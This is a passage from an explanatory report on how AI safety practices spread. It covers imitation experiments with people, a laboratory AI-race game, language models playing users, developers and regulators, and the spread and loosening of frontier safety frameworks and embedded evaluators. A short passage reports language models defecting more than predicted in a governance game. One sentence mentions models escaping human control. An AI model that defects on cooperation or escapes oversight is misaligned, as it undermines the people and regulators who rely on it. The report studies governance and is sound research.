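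The benefit of a practice is also hard to measure when few companies could adopt it. The practice in the example is worth adopting if the risk of a loss without it is above 0.5% per period. Distinguishing the true risk of 1% from 0.5% with reasonable confidence takes data from about 1,600 company-periods without the practice. Nine developers that all skipped it would need 44 years of quarterly reports, whereas 100,000 users would produce enough data in a single period if they noticed their losses. Incident reports are therefore much more promising for users and deployers than for the few developers at the frontier, unless those developers also report near misses, which are presumably more common than losses.

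Even good statistics may not change behaviour for long. The participants in Erev's experiment knew the exact odds but still chose the gamble more often over time. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a study of liver transplants, found little evidence that a failed operation improved the outcome of the next few. It also cautions that the usual statistical methods can make people appear to learn from failure when they haven't.

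Audits raise a even when there has been no accident. If a good reputation is worth 4, audits make the practice worth its cost once they expose more than a quarter of pretenders in each period, even if copiers never hear of a loss. Auditing nine developers is feasible. But audits show only whether a company follows a practice, so they will also help keep useless practices going.

The size and frequency of penalties also matter. Erev notes that people who only read about penalties react more strongly to a rare, severe fine than to a frequent, small one, and that experience reverses this. A 1% chance of a fine of 200 would recreate the problem in the example, since most companies that skipped the practice would never pay it and their peers would see them go unpunished. A charge of 1 in every period would stop the decline even among Fermi copiers who look only at the latest result. An insurer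 could do this by charging careless companies a higher premium each quarter, if it could tell which ones were careless.

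## Experiments with people and with language models

Laboratory experiments can test whether people copy whoever earns more. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people react mainly to what others do and only weakly, if at all, to what others earn. In experimental markets, they copy successful competitors more readily.

### How often people switch without a model to copy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) replaced the simulated members of a network model with real people. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a virtual grid and, in each of 25 rounds, chose either to cooperate with all four or to defect against all four. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40,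 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, students saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the experimenters reshuffled them each round.

The students' behaviour roughly followed the Fermi rule. The further their earnings fell below those of the best-paid neighbour who had chosen the other strategy, the more likely they were to switch. The best-fitting intensity of selection was β = 1.20 with payoffs in euros, which means a 77% chance of switching when the neighbour earned €1 more and a 50% chance when both earned the same. In separate fits for the two strategies, cooperators whose earnings equalled the neighbour's switched about 53% of the time, but defectors only about 31%.

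Students also switched when they had nobody to copy. Among defectors whose four neighbours had all defected, 25% cooperated in the next round. Among cooperators surrounded by cooperators, 28% defected, although this figure comes from only 45 cases. In the models, a member who explores picks a strategy at random and so keeps the old one half the time. A switching rate of 25% therefore corresponds to an exploration probability of about 0.5. Modellers usually assume a much lower probability. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory concentrates on low rates. In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) use 0.02 in simulations of people who copy each other's ways of making predictions.

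The predictions depend heavily on the exploration rate. The unprofitable practice in the earlier example (Δ = −0.2) settled at about 2.5% adoption with exploration at 0.01, but it would settle at about 45% with exploration at 0.5. An observer could easily mistake a practice with that much adoption for one that is nearly profitable.

Frequent exploration also weakens the effect of networks. Cooperation in the experiment started at about 70% and declined in much the same way whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled. Simulations reproduced the decline when they included as much random choice as the students showed, and the network made almost no difference there either. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, limits the conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. The limit is reasonable because students became less erratic. Copying the best-paid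 neighbour failed to explain 38% of choices at the start, and the fitted curve falls to about 15% by the last round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that switching without a neighbour to copy became rarer but stayed substantial.

Some of this exploration may not be random. A defector among defectors may cooperate in the hope of starting something better, and a cooperator among cooperators can see that defecting would earn more. The equations don't model such reasons, so the exploration term includes the choices that result from them.

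### Do neighbours' earnings matter?

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 people in Aragon, Spain. They placed 625 on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an unequal network where people had between 2 and 16. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting while the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected. Everyone kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds.

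Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along almost identical curves. Simulations in which members copy better-paid neighbours had predicted much more cooperation, especially on the unequal network. Participants' own last choice and their neighbours' choices predicted what they did next. Participants also saw their neighbours' earnings, but the largest gap between their own earnings and a neighbour's did not predict their next choice. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. People who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, and having more cooperating neighbours did not make them more likely to. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

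The experiment only partly tests the idea that safe hubs could spread safety through an AI industry. In the race simulations, hubs influenced others because members compared total winnings. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues instead showed participants earnings per neighbour, which removes most of a hub's apparent advantage. Their network also contained few hubs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well-connected people behave. Even so, hubs can spread safety through their profits only if others respond to those profits.

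The German students appeared to respond to earnings, but the Spanish participants did not. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed both data sets together with a third from Madrid, in which 169 people each had eight neighbours. Traulsen and two of his original co-authors took part in the reanalysis.

In the three experiments, between 63% and 76% of choices matched the last choice of the best-paid person in the neighbourhood. With only two options, though, many choices match by chance. Grujić and colleagues 1,000 times moved each person's sequence of choices to a random place on the grid, so that supposed neighbours had not played each other. They found about as many matches as before.

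The Fermi curve has another possible explanation. In the German experiment, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earned €0.30 × k, so low earnings meant few cooperating neighbours. A cooperator who earned little and then defected might have envied richer defectors or been fed up with cooperating alone. When Grujić and colleagues compared only students with the same number of cooperating neighbours, earnings no longer predicted switching. In their simulations, moody conditional cooperators, who ignore earnings, produced a Fermi-like curve, but Fermi copiers did not produce the moody pattern.

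Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated the two explanations by hiding earnings from some participants. They had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on the same kind of 4 × 4 grid. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. In both groups, cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds.

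Individual switching did differ between people who could see earnings and people who could not. By the fitted equation, both groups switched strategy about 29% of the time when there was no payoff difference. When the difference was 10 points in the neighbours' favour, people who saw earnings switched about 44% of the time, against 35% for people who did not. The rise from 29% to 35% cannot come from copying higher earners, because people in that group did not know who earned more. This supports the view that part of the Fermi curve is a side effect of reacting to choices. The additional rise to 44% is the best evidence in these games that earnings matter too.

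That evidence is less certain than the published significance levels imply, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as a separate data point, although each person made 50 decisions and the experiment had only nine sessions. They point out that seeing a richer neighbour might provoke an emotional reaction instead of a deliberate attempt to copy success. Either reaction would spread a profitable strategy, so the distinction matters less for the equations than for changing the behaviour.

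### Why people copy more in markets

Experiments with simulated markets give imitation more support. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) had participants run competing firms and choose how much to produce, and varied the information participants received. Some participants copied successful firms when they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive. Others chose the best response to their rivals' latest output. Information about other firms' output and profits made markets more competitive, while information about demand and costs made them less competitive.

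Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007), in *Imitation*, then varied whether participants could observe their competitors, people in the same role in other markets, or both. Whom firms observe can change how strongly they compete. In the three-firm market described earlier, a firm that raises its output from 30 to 32 earns less than before (896 instead of 900) but more than its rivals. If firms can see only their competitors, the rivals copy it, and competition intensifies. If they can see only their counterparts in an identical market where everyone still produces 30, the firm sees its counterpart earn 900 and goes back to 30.

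Both groups copy whoever earned more, but they move in opposite directions. Apesteguia and colleagues found that a theory built on this idea predicted the differences between their treatments well. Participants were also more likely to copy a more successful choice when the payoff difference was larger. In the 2003 version of the paper, they write that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate.

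Participants' knowledge of the game probably explains much of the disagreement between results from markets and prisoner's dilemmas. In the dilemmas, everyone had the payoff table, which showed that defecting never earned less in a round than cooperating, whatever the neighbours did. Participants could learn this without seeing a neighbour's earnings, but they didn't know whether others would cooperate. In a market with unknown demand, other people's profits are the main clue to what works. However, Grujić and Lenaerts cite market experiments on both sides.

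An AI developer is more like a participant who does not know the demand. It has no table showing what safety testing earns, so it can learn from a rival's success if that success is visible. The market experiments also suggest another question for regulators and industry groups, which is whose published results developers will compare with their own. A developer that compares itself with direct competitors may copy a practice that harms the whole industry, and it would be more likely to notice the harm if it looked at similar firms in separate markets.

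### A laboratory AI race

None of these experiments concerned safety. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han came closer in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited people online and paired them to act for rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race model's payoff table set each round's income. When one company chose unsafe development and the other safe, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an expected length of nine rounds.

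Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice every round, followed by the share of unsafe choices that participants actually made from the second round on.

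| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

The three levels (10%, 60% and 90%) fall roughly into the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones of the race model. The shorter race and smaller prize lower the boundaries between zones from 33% and 78% to about 13% and 66%, but each level stays in the same zone. If players stuck to one choice, copying would favour unsafe development at 10% and 60% and safe development at 90%, so the large change should come between 60% and 90%.

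Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would influence how often they chose unsafe development, but the data did not support this prediction either.

The rules may explain the missing difference. Each unsafe choice adds half a step, so whoever chooses unsafe more often wins. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough. The maximum risk applies only to people who choose unsafe in every round, so even when it is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

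People did choose unsafe development somewhat more often at the 10% risk level, but this result is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour in the other two groups did not match their model. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, although nationality did not significantly predict choices. The difference between risk levels is statistically significant when the analysis treats each participant as independent, but not in the regressions that account for two people in the same race influencing each other.

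### Matching a rival is not copying success

With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Participants who had chosen unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

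This could be imitation of success, because an unsafe company always earns more than a safe rival in the same round. It could also be reciprocity, where a participant matches a rival's move to answer it in kind. The two explanations predict different behavior from someone who has just been unsafe against a safe rival. A person who copies higher earners has no reason to change, while a person who reciprocates should switch to safe. The last column gives the odds of an unsafe choice for participants in an average race position, with the odds after two safe moves set to 1. These figures come from the most detailed version of the analysis.

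| Last round | Copying the better-paid | Reciprocity | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Own move safe, rival's unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.8 |
| Own move unsafe, rival's safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0.8 |
| Both unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.3 |

Only the third row distinguishes between the explanations, and it supports reciprocity. People who had just profited from an unsafe move against a safe rival were no more likely to make another unsafe move than people coming from a round in which both were safe. Payoff copiers would have been much more likely to repeat the unsafe move.

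The strength of the effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe development. It finds that an unsafe move by the rival raises the odds of an unsafe move by the participant by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect the fact that some pairs were more unsafe than others throughout. The participant's own last move is a stronger predictor, and in the opposite direction, so people tended to alternate between safe and unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the causal effect of a single move.

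The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less robust still. After a round in which both participants were safe, each step of a lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the participant had been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with a lead making unsafe choices more likely. Trailing participants also had an incentive that real companies lack. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone far behind could be unsafe at no risk, whereas an AI developer can have a serious accident from any position.

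Reciprocity would change what it takes to restore a safety practice. A company that copies success returns to testing only when a company that tests is doing well, whereas a company that reciprocates returns when its rival does, even if neither has profited from testing yet. But a reciprocator has to know what its rival is doing. In the experiment, the screen showed the rival's choice after every round, while developers seldom see each other's safeguards so clearly. If a reciprocator wrongly believes that its rival has dropped a safeguard, it will drop its own, and the rival may then do the same in response.

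### What the fitted model measures

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One is always safe and one is always unsafe. The other two repeat the rival's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. These two reciprocate within a race, while all four strategies spread between races by payoff-based copying under the Fermi rule.

With strong selection (β = 2) and little exploration, the always-unsafe strategy dominates at 10% risk, the reciprocator that starts unsafe at 60%, and the reciprocator that starts safe at 90%. At 90% risk, unsafe choices nearly vanish in the model, whereas real participants made them 56% of the time. The model fits the data best with β = 0.01 and exploration at 0.05.

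A β of 0.01 sounds like almost no response to payoffs, but a win here is worth 100 units. Members copy a peer who earned 100 more with probability 73%, and one who earned 10 more with probability 52%. If the prize counted as 1 unit instead of 100, the same behaviour would have a β of 1. In money, it is 0.5 per pound, compared with 1.20 per euro in the German experiment, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. (They still measure different things, since one concerns earnings from a whole race and the other earnings from a single round.)

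Even this weak preference can add up in a large population. If a strategy earned a constant 10 units more than another and nobody explored, it would spread from one member to a whole population of 100 about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage. An exploration rate of 0.05 keeps reintroducing the other strategies, so the population stays mixed.

The good fit is weak evidence that people copy strategies according to their payoffs. Each participant ran one race and saw no others, so nobody could copy a successful strategy from another race. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people behaved, fixed exploration at 0.05 before choosing the best β, and compared the model with only three unsafe frequencies. A much simpler model, in which all four strategies are equally common regardless of payoffs, does nearly as well. It predicts that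 half of all choices are unsafe, not far from the 56% observed at the two higher risk levels.

Every participant in the experiment also had a rival, so it cannot show how much safer people would have been without one. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation, along with the short, simplified race and the model's small set of fixed strategies. Real races involve many companies, public signals, regulators and reputations, and their accidents can harm outsiders, whereas in the experiment all the risk was private. The researchers suggest testing whether transparency, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown can interrupt the cycle of unsafe replies. Such a test would be more useful than another comparison of risk levels, because it would vary what participants know about each other and what they can promise.

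### Language models as players

Recruiting people for a game with three or four roles is slow and expensive, so some researchers have given the roles to language models. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had them act as users, developers and regulators in a governance game like the one Alalawi and colleagues analysed with equations. Users trusted less than the theory predicted, and the other players defected more. The amount of trust also depended on which language model was playing.

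In the equations, users who adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record can keep regulators active and products safe, as long as enforcement is cheap enough. When language models played the roles, this conditional trust could instead worsen cooperation between the parties. Balabanova and colleagues, whose model adds media commentators, also ran language-model simulations, and found conditions under which safe development emerged in both the equations and the simulations.

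The equations describe where a population ends up after many rounds of copying, so these departures do not refute them. A language model that reads the rules and chooses a move is working from a description, and it can withhold trust from the start for reasons unrelated to any peer's payoff. To test imitation, experimenters would have to show each model the choices and payoffs of others and check whether it switches more often when the others earned more.

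Language models have further problems as substitutes for people or firms. Their training text includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and of AI regulation, so a model asked to play a regulator may reproduce what people write about regulators. The model also has no money at stake, no job to lose and no investors to satisfy. A hundred runs of the same model are much less informative than a hundred people, because the runs share the same training and probably the same biases. Since results depend on the choice of model, an experimenter who used only one could mistake its biases for a general feature of the game.

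The studies are more relevant to AI agents that make such decisions themselves, for example by choosing a supplier or approving another agent's work. Researchers could then test the same systems that companies deploy. They could use Grujić and Lenaerts's design, showing some agents their peers' choices and earnings, showing others only the choices, and comparing how often each group switches. They could also withhold the payoff table, since people seem to rely more on others' success when they cannot calculate the payoffs themselves.

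## What AI developers have adopted and dropped

The best-documented safety practice among AI developers is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Companies date their frameworks and revise them often, so outsiders can see when a company made or weakened a promise.

### From one framework to thirteen

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. It described levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and committed the company to stricter safeguards for any model that reached them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised frameworks too. In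 *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) counted 13 more companies that planned to publish theirs by February 2025.

In February 2025 Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks, and xAI published a draft that it finalised in August. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 frameworks by October 2025. The remaining six came from Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

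These dates fit a copying curve fairly well, but the companies that published later seem more likely to have been keeping a joint promise than copying one another. If one of 16 companies had a framework in September 2023 and three had one in May 2024, the replicator equation with a constant payoff advantage gives about eight by February 2025, and at least seven had published by then. However, 13 of the 16 were working to the same deadline, and at least four of those published in the month it fell due. Companies that copied one another would probably have published at more scattered times.

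Copying may still explain the first few frameworks, and perhaps the promise itself. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and the order of publication is consistent with that. However, Anthropic had hoped from the start to set off a "race to the top", so it has a reason to believe it succeeded. OpenAI could also have already been writing its own framework when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023.

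If the others copied Anthropic, they did so without knowing how its decision would turn out. A framework becomes burdensome mainly when a model reaches one of the capability levels, and Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Most of the 13 companies had published their frameworks by then, and they had seen little of the payoff beyond the public reaction to Anthropic's announcement.

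Some companies did not follow others in publishing safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish one, and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

### What companies took from each other

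Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that matched the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Best provisions combined | Median company | Gap in percentage points |
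|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The combined score of 54% means that the companies' frameworks overlap a good deal but are far from copies of each other. If all 12 companies had copied one framework word for word, combining their best provisions would add nothing, and the combined score would equal the median, 18%. If each company had instead picked 18% of the practices at random, the combined score would be about 91%, the chance that at least one of the 12 would pick any given practice.

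This comparison is rough. Stelling and colleagues gave partial credit for many practices, which lowers the combined score whether or not companies copied each other. Overlap can also arise without copying, because some promises are easier to make than others and all 12 companies had signed the same commitments in Seoul.

Companies have adopted general features more widely than demanding ones. Ten of the 12 frameworks score at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But only G42 has a formal risk committee of senior managers, and only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use.

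The documents are public, so lack of information can't explain why the best provisions didn't spread. Governance has the widest gap, even though banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal audits for decades. Companies may have copied what made them look responsible and left out what would have restricted their managers. Or they may watch too few of their peers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers, whose staff may not study smaller companies' frameworks.

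A third possibility is that the best provisions are not worth copying. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models face less pressure to do what they write, so an ambitious text commits them to little. A published promise also doesn't guarantee action. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The number of participants is a poor guide to how much practices have changed, as it was in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

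### Promises that depend on rivals

As frameworks spread, companies also began adding competitor-contingent commitments, whose terms depend on what rival developers do. Many of these are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a company can argue that strict safeguards on its own model would achieve little.

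Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow provision allowing the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found broader provisions at six companies.

| Company | Date | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
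| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its critical threshold applies only if a threat would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
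| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |

The provisions differ in strength. Microsoft and Amazon don't mention lowering safeguards, and Williams and colleagues only infer that rivals' models might be included in the comparison. OpenAI sets the most conditions for itself. It must rigorously confirm the rival's weakness, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

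Google DeepMind removed its line in September 2025. Williams and colleagues note that the new version still lets the company adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. Stelling and colleagues consider the September version looser because it newly allows the company to justify a release by comparing its added risk with competitors'. The two accounts concern different sentences, but both imply that Google DeepMind's promises still depended on its rivals after it removed the best-known line.

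The other five provisions all appeared within about six months of Anthropic's, so they may have spread by copying. But three of them were in first frameworks that were due in February 2025 anyway, and a company that feared being undercut could have thought of the idea independently. The strongest of these provisions resemble reciprocity more than imitation of success, because under them Anthropic and OpenAI would lower their safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, whether or not the rival was earning more.

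### Why a rival's safeguards are hard to judge

To use such a provision properly, a company must determine how capable the rival's model is, how well protected it is, and whether lowering its own safeguards would increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably determine any of these.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without knowing whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases that exaggerate the model's abilities. Some of the rival's safeguards are confidential, and others don't show in the model's behaviour. Different methods can give equal protection, so a missing safeguard doesn't prove that a rival is careless. If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities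 or underestimates its safeguards, the mistake gives the company a reason to lower its own safeguards.

Small errors of this kind can accumulate. Suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards and take turns adjusting them. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10% and weakens its own to 5% above that estimate, so every adjustment leaves one company at 94.5% of the other's level. After ten adjustments, the safeguards are at about 57% of their original strength, although each company always believed it was the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this if OpenAI can get the information.

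Even correct estimates may not justify lowering safeguards. Harmful health advice reaches more people if a second popular model starts giving it. Two models that each carry a 1% risk of escaping human control pose roughly twice the danger of one. Williams and colleagues consider the argument for lowering safeguards stronger for misuse but still doubtful, because an attacker may not know which model is least protected, or may combine two models with different strengths. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

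### Anthropic's change of policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The previous version committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable, by pausing if necessary. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. The company also added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

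Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

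That reason points to foresight. No careful developer had paused and lost its position to a careless one, so Anthropic had no such outcome to learn from. But it did learn from its own experience. In its February announcement, Anthropic writes that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected and that governments had acted slowly. It also cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that the highest level of security for AI models is not currently possible and would probably need government help. A company that had grown tired of a burdensome promise might give the same reasons, so its motives can't be inferred from them.

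An appendix on competitors describes three situations. "Highly capable" here roughly means that a model could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has dramatically accelerated progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
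| All competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for about the same effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The third commitment is an unusual written rule for copying rivals. Anthropic would compare safeguards by how much they reduce risk, regardless of whether the rival had profited, and would copy only improvements. The condition on cost also guards against copying a rival whose position is too different from Anthropic's, a mistake that simple imitators make. But the rule depends on strong evidence about the rival's safeguard, so it will work best for practices that companies choose to show each other.

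None of the three situations covers the one Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The company writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases. Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, and the first made explicit that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic still listed the July version as current when it last updated its policy page, on December 2.

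### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about losing hard commitments, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if others didn't make similar ones. The record partly supports him. The October 2024 provision did allow for lower safeguards, but the 2023 one covered only extreme emergencies, so it was reasonable to read the first policy as a firm promise.

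*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research centre GovAI, is a mixed assessment of the rewrite. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and it values the new reports even though they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, more than they found at xAI or Google DeepMind. Between February and August 2025, for example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without clear justification.

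The harshest criticism came from reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

That claim is hard to accept as an account of how the loosening began, because Google DeepMind made its promises conditional a year before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI did so ten months before it. Anthropic's October 2024 provision is a better candidate for an example that others copied. GovAI's worry is easier to test, because it concerns what companies do after February 2026. The institute's evidence ends on June 3, which gave companies little more than three months to react.

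The same index shows why "adopting a framework" is too broad a description. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, five developers published fuller frameworks while the leaders retreated from the promise to pause. A count of frameworks would show a stable or growing practice even as that promise, its most expensive part, was disappearing.

Ratings could make safety easier for customers and job applicants to see, and so raise its payoff. But raters rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues score Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while the institute's reviewers rate Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's. Their methods differ too. Stelling and colleagues assess only written commitments and mark down vague wording, while the institute's panel uses its own judgement on a wider set of evidence. A company that wanted to copy the better framework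 would therefore choose a different one depending on which rating it read.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, AI developers began to adopt a newer practice, the use of embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work within a company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed them for the whole industry in an essay that autumn. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic voluntarily and unilaterally committed to using them. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

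| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | Mid-November |
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

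METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from early November, shows how such terms can work. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that admits evaluators on these terms therefore has to accept some public disagreement.

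OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, so OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic's decision or responding to its public challenge to the industry. It is very unlikely to have seen the practice succeed first, because METR's review appeared on November 5, and a company would struggle to read it, judge how it had affected Anthropic and reach agreements with four organisations in the week or two before OpenAI's announcement.

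Other explanations fit the timing too. Amodei mentions that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, so both companies may have been responding to the government or trying to get ahead of it. METR works with both and could have carried the idea, or even particular terms, from one to the other. The date OpenAI's talks with its evaluators began would be the most useful evidence. If they began before Anthropic's first public proposal, OpenAI didn't copy the idea from that proposal. Some form of influence would be much more likely if the talks began just afterwards.

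The practice is also too new for anyone to know whether it will last. Two companies have adopted it, but neither has yet had to decide whether to keep evaluators who published something seriously damaging.

### Law, shared shocks and pressure from staff

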